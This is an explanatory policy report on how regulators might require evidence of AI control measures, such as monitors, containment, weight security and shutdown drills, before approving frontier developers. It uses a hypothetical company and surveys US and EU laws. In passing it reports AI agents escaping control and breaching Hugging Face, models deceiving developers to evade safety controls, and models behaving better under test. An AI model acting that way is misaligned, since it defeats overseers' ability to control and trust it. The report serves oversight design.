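# Evidence of adequate control measures as a condition for approving an AI developer

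## What approval means and what a developer has to show

In AI regulation, approval is permission that a developer must get from a public authority before training a powerful model, using it inside the company or releasing it to customers. Governments already require similar approval for new drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Since about 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed requiring it for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. To get approval, a company would have to provide evidence that it can keep the model, its users and the files that contain it within set limits.

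Northmere, an invented company, has 400 employees, spends about $2 billion a year on AI research and has one large model, Northmere-4, which can write software and run it without a person signing off on each step. Northmere wants to use the model for its own research now (an internal deployment) and sell access to it in six months. In this example, the law where Northmere operates requires approval for both.

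### Testing tied to a veto

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), a regulator requires a firm to run tests before some later step, such as putting a product on sale, and uses the data from those tests to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company tests a molecule on animals and then on people in phased trials, sends the agency a very large dossier, and waits for its decision.

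The two parts are effective mainly because they are linked. A drug company follows the agency's rules on trials because it cannot sell without results that the agency accepts. The regulator also tends to set a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. And a firm that expects to seek approval for another product has a reason to behave well over this one. The same would apply to Northmere if it plans a Northmere-5.

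Other arrangements lack one part or the other. Registration only makes a model known to the government. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a scheme in which a developer would tell the government, in confidence, how large the model is, what data went into it, which tests the company ran and what risks it knows of. The developer would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. The government could suspend a registration if a serious danger came to light, which makes registration harder to distinguish from approval once a model is in use. Under a disclosure duty, a company may have to report test results but still decides for itself whether to go ahead. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which a later administration rescinded, required developers to report certain results but not to get the government's consent.

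Liability comes later still, when a court makes a company pay for harm that has already happened. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives the usual reason for not relying on liability alone, which is that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to deal with afterwards. A draft bill that the AI company Anthropic has shared with members of Congress falls between liability and approval. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The government would then carry the burden of proof, whereas under approval the applicant carries it and any gap in the evidence counts against them.

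Regulators could require approval at several stages. Smith sketches separate licences for the data centre, for training and for deployment, and argues that regulating deployment alone would not be enough, because a rival state could steal a model trained in a poorly secured data centre. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider approval for training a model, for publishing its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and for offering access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's own servers. They point to nuclear power, where a company needs a permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it.

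### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would suit AI. They examine, one by one, the conditions that drug approval depends on, which took most of a century to develop.

A drug regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. But Northmere can train its model further on a small set of examples one day and connect it to new software tools the next, and either change may alter what the model can do. Someone then has to decide whether the result is a new product and whether earlier tests still apply.

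An AI model can be stolen from a company's servers or do damage before it is released, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf and do little harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Carpenter and Ezell had asked two years earlier whether approval might have to start during development, and the breach is a fairly strong argument that it should.

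Risk is also harder to measure for AI than for drugs. Drug regulators know that many drugs strain the liver and what liver damage looks like, and they can estimate its probability from a large trial. Nobody has a base rate for many of the worst AI harms, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, helps only with dangers that the attackers think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a model may behave better in a test than in use.

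Drug trials are also hard to hide because they involve hospitals, funders and outside statisticians, whereas AI training happens inside one company. Very large training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice them. This gives a regulator some view from outside the company, but less if capable models become cheap to build or the work moves abroad.

Even the FDA struggles to get companies to complete the studies they promise when it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies, or 31%. An AI regulator could face the same problem, because much of the evidence about a control measure can only build up after approval. A developer's promise to supply that evidence later is worth little unless the regulator can enforce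 it.

They think the two greatest obstacles to approval are enforcement and the lack of settled indicators of catastrophic risk, though they don't call approval impossible. They think AI regulation can learn from drug regulation mostly by looking at how it developed. Under the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act, the federal government could inspect drugs already on the market and remove them, but it couldn't block them before sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Regulators could likewise start with lighter AI rules, such as registration and reporting, and learn which definitions and tests hold up. They admit that society may not recover from the first serious failure under this plan.

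The FDA sometimes approves drugs based on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer life. An AI regulator will need surrogates too, because nobody can run a trial that counts catastrophes. It might use the share of deliberately planted bad actions that a monitoring program catches. But drug regulators can check their surrogates against later deaths, and an AI regulator may never have a comparable check, so it should trust its surrogates less.

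### Approving the company or the model

Because it is hard to define what counts as a new product, some writers propose regulating the developer instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules should apply to the company, but they take no position on whether developers should need permission at all.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than drug making. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail. Some of the failures that worry them don't depend on the properties of any model. A foreign state might steal a powerful training method that a company guarded badly, an employee might sabotage safety-critical systems, or management might quietly abolish an internal check.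 Other risks come from combinations of models. A capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons might work alongside a weaker model that does, and an assessor who looked at each alone could pass both.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, that the rules cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This would include Northmere. Courts have long experience with companies that split their spending among subsidiaries to avoid a rule, and there are few firms at the frontier to watch. But if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, a rule for big spenders will miss those developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they "do not have any very good answer" to this objection.

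*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, makes the same point. It argues that models differ greatly in capability, risk and how their developers release them, and that small organisations can build influential ones, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. It calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" and recommends choosing a threshold to fit the purpose of the rule. The report objects to measures such as head count, which would make Northmere look like a minor firm, and to rules that cover huge companies merely trying AI out. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold avoids both problems because it counts only spending on advanced AI. The DeepSeek example still counts against their threshold, because a developer can build a strong model without spending heavily.

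The choice between approving companies and approving models is less stark for an applicant than the debate suggests, because some evidence concerns the company and some concerns a particular model. Northmere's staff vetting, computer security and incident handling cover every model it owns. Evidence of how well a monitor catches bad actions by Northmere-4 is specific to that model in a particular set-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because a sound verdict on one component can lead to a wrong verdict on the overall risk. That is a reason to add company evidence while keeping the model evidence. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require both a charter for the company and federal approval of each high-risk system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches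 Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

### Five kinds of control measure

A control measure is any technical or organisational arrangement that keeps a model's actions, its users or access to its weights within set limits. A safeguard is a technical control measure that blocks or detects harmful requests, outputs or actions. Northmere's measures fall into five groups.

- Limits on users. Northmere offers the model's strongest computer-security functions only to firms whose identity it has checked.
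- Monitoring of the model's actions. A second program reads every command that Northmere-4 issues and holds suspicious ones until a person has looked at them.
- Containment of training and test environments. Northmere runs its riskiest tests on machines with no network connection, an arrangement known as air-gapping.
- Security of the weights. No single employee can copy the file that holds them.
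- The ability to stop the system or roll it back. Northmere keeps the previous version ready and can move every customer to it within minutes.

The groups depend on one another. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without Northmere's monitor, customer checks or off switch, so weak security undermines many of the other measures.

### Does it exist, is it carried out, does it work

For every measure on that list, an assessor has to establish whether it exists, whether it is carried out, and whether it works. Northmere's application, for example, describes a monitor that reads all of the model's commands. The assessor has to check that the monitor is running software that the commands really pass through. The assessor also has to check that it runs every day and for every team, since engineers might have switched it off for one research group in March because it slowed them down.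 Finally, the assessor has to check that it catches the commands it should catch. A yes to one question doesn't settle the others, because a monitor can run without a break for a year and still miss nearly everything that matters.

Two kinds of evidence help answer these questions. Design evidence shows that a measure would work if the company carried it out as described. Suppose Northmere's staff plant 500 harmful commands in a trial and the monitor flags 480. This is design evidence that the monitor catches 96% of commands of that sort under trial conditions. Operating evidence shows that the company carried out the measure over a period and that it worked. Six months of logs would help if they record what share of commands the monitor read, how many alerts it raised and how soon a person dealt with each.

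| Group | Design evidence | Operating evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | A trial in which testers apply with false identities | Records of accepted, refused and closed accounts |
| Monitoring | The share of planted harmful commands that the monitor flags | Logs of coverage, alerts and staff responses |
| Containment | An inspection of the test machines for routes to the internet | Network records from the tests themselves |
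| Security of weights | An attempted theft by hired specialists | Access logs, with a reason for each entry |
| Stop or roll back | A timed drill on a copy of the system | Times from real shutdowns and unannounced drills |

Operating evidence is easy to misread. Six months without an alert could mean that the model behaved well or that the monitor cannot detect harmful actions. Planting a few harmful commands in live work, without telling the staff who handle alerts, would help distinguish these cases.

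The evidence a developer can offer also depends on when it applies. When Northmere first applies to use Northmere-4 internally, it has no operating record for that model and can offer only design evidence and its history with earlier models. By the time it applies to sell access, it should have six months of records, and an assessor can fairly ask for them. Those records go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

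### What the regulator may be unable to see

Some of the evidence is in the model's internals, which are the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while handling a request), the gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would change the result) and the training code. Inputs and outputs are not internals. A person who can only send requests to a model and read its replies has query access.

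A model is hard to understand even with access to its internals. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can trace a fault to its cause, but a neural network's operations come from an automatic search through training data. Hadfield notes that people cannot currently interpret the result, which runs to hundreds of billions of steps. Researchers with this access can still look for signs that outputs alone would not reveal, which matters if a model behaves better when someone is testing it.

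A regulator may lack that access for several reasons, of which trade secrecy is the most familiar. Hadfield contrasts AI with patented technologies, whose owners must publish how they work, and with cars or medical devices, which a regulator can buy and take apart. But secrecy is a weaker objection to confidential disclosure to the government than it looks, since tax authorities see commercial secrets all the time. *The California Report* argues that companies could share sensitive commercial information with government at little risk, provided the government can keep it secure. That condition matters a great deal for model weights, because every extra copy and every extra person with access gives a thief another way to steal them.

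Skilled staff are also scarce, and a regulator gains little from a right to see a model's activations if its staff cannot analyse them. Smith observes that machine learning expertise is found in industry and universities and is lacking in the federal government, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say much the same. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell put the number of bank examiners in US government agencies at more than 60,000 in 2022.

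In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits what the government can force a company to disclose. *The California Report* notes that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. Under that test, a demand for access logs seems more likely to be upheld than a demand that Northmere publish its opinion of its own dangers. Mark and Scher think the Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though courts have not settled the point. They also conclude that a federal agency would need a new act of Congress to set up an approval system. After the November 2026 elections left different parties in control of Congress and the White House, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described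 the scope and timing of any new AI laws as uncertain.

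## What current laws and proposals require developers to submit

Very few laws require an AI developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a frontier model. California and New York require a developer to publish documents, after which it may release the model. The European Union requires an assessment before sale only for AI in certain sensitive uses, and in most cases the developer does the assessment itself. The most detailed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no approval step for models. Representative Jayapal's framework and *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, would make permission depend on evidence of control, but neither is law.

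The documents still matter because a later approval system would probably start from them, but different rules require them to prove different things. A disclosure rule requires Northmere to describe its precautions truthfully, a compliance rule requires evidence that it carried them out, and an adequacy rule requires evidence that they are good enough for the risk. If Northmere's monitor misses half of all harmful commands, the company can satisfy a disclosure rule by admitting it and a compliance rule by running the monitor every day as promised, but only an adequacy rule would force it to build a better monitor.

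| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Permission before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, report on each model, summaries of internal risk, incident reports | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Registration, safety framework, model reports, incident reports | The public and a new state office | No |
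| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Technical file and declaration of conformity | National authorities on request, and sometimes an outside assessor | No, but an assessment comes first, usually the developer's own |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation and, from signatories of a code, a Model Report | The Commission's AI Office | No |
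| FRONTIER Act | House bill, in committee when last reported | Safety framework, model reports, internal risk summaries, a statement of identity | The public and the Department of Commerce | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Safety plans, model reports, incident reports | The public and the Department of Commerce | No |
| California's November recommendations | Not binding | Evidence of meeting state standards and of being able to shut a model down | Licensed verifiers and the state | Independent verification at every stage |
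| ControlAI's licences | Campaign proposal | Risk plans and shutdown procedures | A new federal regulator | Yes, starting with training |

### Which developers the rules cover

Suppose that Northmere used 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train Northmere-4 and has earned $300 million in each of the past three years, mostly from older products. Whether it must submit any evidence depends on how each law's thresholds treat computing and earnings.

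California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Northmere, whose revenue is below that threshold, must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework, even though it spends $2 billion a year on research. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, The Paypers reports, and would not cover Northmere at all.

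Rules that count spending do catch it. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three sizes, based on the previous 36 months:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

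Northmere, with $900 million in revenue and $6 billion in spending, is a large developer, so it would have to submit a framework and regular reports. Only very large developers would have to hire an outside organisation to judge whether their controls are adequate, so Northmere would be exempt from that requirement even if its model were as capable as any rival's. Anthropic's proposal would also cover Northmere. Baker Botts explains that the rules in the policy framework behind the draft bill apply to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

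The thresholds for computing power also differ. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. ControlAI's proposal would also require a licence from 10²⁵ operations.

Cheaper training weakens any fixed threshold, and the FRONTIER Act makes this worse because the Commerce official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state might then need more legislation.

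### Publish and report in California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to a California Assembly analysis. The framework is the company's written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. National Law Review adds that the framework must explain how the company uses national and international standards, assesses its risk thresholds and applies its mitigations, and that the company must review it every year.

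Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer publishes a transparency report on the model's capabilities, limits and safety assessments. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing.

Northmere wants to start by using its model internally. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, and must send the state summaries of the results of its assessments. If Northmere were large enough for these requirements to apply, it would have sent about two summaries by the time it began selling access. The office would learn something about the risks of internal use, but Northmere would already have been using the model for months.

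SB 53 gives officials little basis for finding a framework too weak. A California Assembly (2025) analysis of an earlier draft noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes the requirements as focused largely on public reporting. The duty to comply with a published framework makes the developer's promises legally binding. But it may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company that promises less has fewer obligations it could violate.

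*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies with the technical knowledge design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. Later laws can then draw on what officials learn. I think this is a good argument for starting with disclosure, though it depends on officials checking the evidence.

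According to The Paypers, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register through a state portal by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, and to publish safety frameworks and model reports. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will oversee them. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review the frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. Technical staff will therefore probably at least read what companies submit, but a company doesn't need a favourable review before it releases a model. Illinois' SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027, imposes similar duties and adds outside compliance audits.

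Deadlines for reporting incidents vary too. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours. The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. According to National Law Review's summary, SB 53 covers a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury, as well as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A model that escaped without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer might not count. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

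### The European Union's two sets of duties

The EU AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it does a job the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or grading exams, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. Being powerful doesn't make Northmere-4 high-risk, but a customer that builds a hiring tool on it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to produce the evidence.

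Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what a provider must put in a system's technical file. The file describes the system's design and training data, how people can oversee it, and how the provider manages risk and security. It also includes test reports signed and dated by the responsible staff, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The provider must finish the file before the system goes on the market and keep the file for ten years in case a national authority asks for it.

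For most of the listed uses, the provider then checks its own file and quality procedures against the Act and signs a declaration of conformity. An outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body, reviews some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside assessment. Because a notified body can refuse a certificate, its review is the closest thing to approval in the Act. The Act also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, which is an adequacy test on paper, but in most cases the provider decides whether its own system passes.

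These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The duties Northmere would face if it sold access in Europe are those for general-purpose models, which already apply. Every provider must keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

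A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a Model Report for each model they put on the market. In it, they must justify going ahead by explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and how much safety margin remains. They must also describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. Developers that haven't signed must show in some other way that they meet the Act.

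The Model Report comes closest to an argument that control measures are adequate, among the documents that frontier developers now produce for regulators. If Northmere wrote one, it would have to explain why a monitor that misses 4% of planted harmful commands is good enough, and what change in the model would undermine that conclusion. However, the developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree with its reasoning.

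Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The Model Report is therefore more than a formality, because the Commission can follow up on a weak argument. But the Commission has to start that process, and customers may already be using the model by then.

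### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act would copy much of California's approach and fill some of its gaps. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. The office of Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner, says the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, Saxena reports.

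A large developer would have to publish a framework and follow it, as in California. The framework would have to explain how the developer sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside assessors, protects unpublished weights, responds to incidents, and decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. The developer would still make both of those decisions, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so an official could tell a developer that its framework leaves something out.

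The developer publishes a transparency report before or when it releases a model. The report includes every catastrophic risk assessment the developer made of the model under its framework, the results, and how far outsiders took part. It doesn't have to include operating evidence, such as logs of how often staff answered the monitor's alerts. The developer may redact trade secrets or details of its defences if it explains each redaction and sends the department a full copy. This is sensible because an unredacted public version could help an attacker.

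The bill does not count internal use as deployment, so no transparency report would be due when Northmere first uses the model for its own research. As in California, the company would send a summary of internal risks every three months.

Under one clause, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence requirement, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. A developer could file a fully compliant statement without having any control measures. The requirement would give officials a list of companies to watch and people to call in an emergency, but no evidence of safety.

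The bill's adequacy rule applies only to very large developers. An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, would assess whether their measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Large developers like Northmere would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own framework.

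Anthropic's draft also relies on safety plans, public reports on new models and incident reports, and it would override some state laws on the same subjects. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. Baker Botts says the government could ask a judge to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. So a developer could submit poor evidence of control and still release its model, unless the government could prove such a risk.

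### Proposals that demand more

California may soon require more than disclosure. On 18 November, the Governor announced recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check companies against them throughout training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Northmere would then have to meet a standard it did not write, a large change from SB 53. How much this demands of companies will depend on the standards. If they require only that a company have a monitor, the company could comply with a poor one.

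Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). This is one of the more practical demands in the proposals because an assessor can watch Northmere run a shutdown drill and time it. In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act also concerns stopping a model, as its title indicates, but a legal power to do so is of little use if the developer has never tested whether it can shut the model down.

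Other recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. A cap could affect Northmere, which wants to use Northmere-4 for its own research. An assessor would need to know how much of that research the model does alone.

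UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that these recommendations need legislation to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on that legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

Britain is at an earlier stage. On the same day as California's announcement, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists pre-release safety evidence among the gaps in British regulation, along with legal powers of access to models, controls on internal deployment and a power to stop a model.

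ControlAI goes furthest, proposing that a federal regulator issue three types of licence. Developers would need the first to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down systems that turn out to be too dangerous. Data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would need the second, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A data centre at that threshold would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the rule would cover many sites that could not train such a model alone in a reasonable time. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need the third, which they could get automatically if the product closely resembled one that already had a licence.

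Requiring a licence before training could cover damage during development, but it would limit what the applicant can prove. Northmere could show its shutdown procedure, its security and its record with earlier models, but it could not test its monitor on a model that doesn't exist yet. A regulator would have to decide based on plans alone, or make the licence depend on further evidence during training.

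ControlAI would also ban some kinds of AI. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, and they should not let AI systems improve or develop other AI systems. If Northmere's internal research involves using Northmere-4 to build Northmere-5, Northmere could not get permission for it, whatever evidence it submitted. The brief would allow other systems with worrying capabilities if the developer can make a robust safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The brief doesn't explain how strong that argument would have to be.

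### When the evidence is false or missing

Under approval regulation, an applicant can't sell its product if evidence is missing, whereas under most of these laws the developer pays a fine and the model can stay on sale in the meantime.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Northmere, for example, spends $1 million on research in less than five hours. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. According to National Law Review, they apply when a large developer doesn't publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance or fails to report an incident. New York can fine a company $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It can also take action against companies that don't register, though a state spokesperson would not tell reporters how that would work.

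The FRONTIER Act's maximum is also $1 million, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A framework that was 100 days late could cost Northmere $100 million, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order the company to comply. Leaving out the disclosure statement would cost $10,000 a day. The bill bans knowingly false statements in transparency reports but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exemption is fair to a company that honestly reports a test result that later proves wrong. It may also make violations hard to prove, since an official would have to show what the company knew.

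In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving wrong, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. For high-risk systems, the usual maximum fine for misleading an authority or a notified body is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

Older laws can apply too. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging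 Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet tested the allegations. If the state wins, a developer's public assurances about its control measures could have legal consequences even where no AI law required them.

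## Stating the claim and the standard of proof

Public assurances like those in California's complaint against OpenAI are hard to test because they don't specify which models the company controls or how well. An application for approval that promises only "appropriate control measures" has the same problem, since Northmere could call its measures appropriate whatever Northmere-4 did. An assessor can't judge the application unless the company makes a claim that could turn out to be false.

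### A claim that can fail

Northmere's first draft reads, "We use appropriate control measures to operate our models safely." After some work, the claim for internal use becomes:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, 120 named engineers will use Northmere-4.2 to write and run software on the company's research network. Each of the five control measures in this application will meet its stated performance level, and together they will keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low.

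The new version specifies the model, the use and the users. It specifies the model because a test of version 4.1 may prove little about a model that Northmere has since trained further. It also sets a performance level for each measure, so having a monitor is no longer enough. After the claim's end date, Northmere needs fresh evidence.

The harm is the hardest part of the claim to define. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Ten separate attacks that each caused $200 million in damage would not count. Harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same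 form would not count either.

Other definitions set a higher threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a University of York critique of AI safety cases, quotes one by the AI researcher Joshua Clymer and colleagues that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The critique points out that if a developer has accidentally trained a model to pursue the wrong goal, such a threshold leaves it unclear whether that flaw is a hazard from the start or only once the likely damage reaches billions of dollars.

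Northmere can avoid this problem by putting the catastrophe in its main claim and smaller, observable failures in the claims beneath it. One such failure would be a harmful command that runs before anyone has reviewed it. The application could then fail in its first week without anyone getting hurt.

### Rules, principles and the evidence each requires

The law determines how much of this claim Northmere may write for itself. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol, from high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. Many requirements fall between the two.

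Suppose a rule requires a monitor to read every command an AI agent issues. Northmere can prove it complies by handing over logs, an assessor with modest training can check them, and the company knows in advance what will pass. But the logs wouldn't show whether the monitor works. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can encourage this sort of box-ticking and quickly go out of date.

Under a principle that developers must keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, Northmere needs more than the logs. It has to explain why reading commands lowers the risk, how well its monitor reads them, and what could still go wrong. The regulator has to judge an argument that no other applicant has made in quite the same form. This process costs more, and the company can't be sure what the regulator will decide.

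Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely monitoring how developers apply them, and probably moving towards rules over time. They assume that the risks are changing fast, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because they also assume that regulators have limited expertise, and an official without enough expertise may miss the flaw in a confidently written 200-page argument. They recognise this problem and urge governments to build regulatory capacity quickly.

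Until that happens, rules make sense for the best-understood measures, and Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could already be rules. A regulator could forbid any arrangement that lets one employee copy the weights, or require monthly shutdown drills. A rule on how a monitor should recognise subtle sabotage in software would be much harder to write.

The FRONTIER Act mixes the two approaches. It sets a general standard in the statute and would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Each independent verification organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of verification, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law. But one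 verifier might accept a monitor that catches 90% of planted harmful commands while another insists on 99%. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of each verifier's plan adequate, but that would prevent this inconsistency only if the Under Secretary had a view on what detection rate is enough.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The test in the FRONTIER Act weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Northmere is too small for the test to apply, but if its own regulator adopted the test, the company would have to estimate the model's benefits and how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be with the control measures in place. It would then have to show that the benefits outweigh the risk.

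Suppose Northmere-4 brings benefits worth $3 billion a year, and the worst plausible accident would do $100 billion of damage. If the chance of that accident is 2% a year, the expected damage is $2 billion a year, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes the test. Few people would be comfortable with a 1-in-50 chance, every year, of a $100 billion disaster. The test allows it because the amount of risk it permits rises with the model's benefits.

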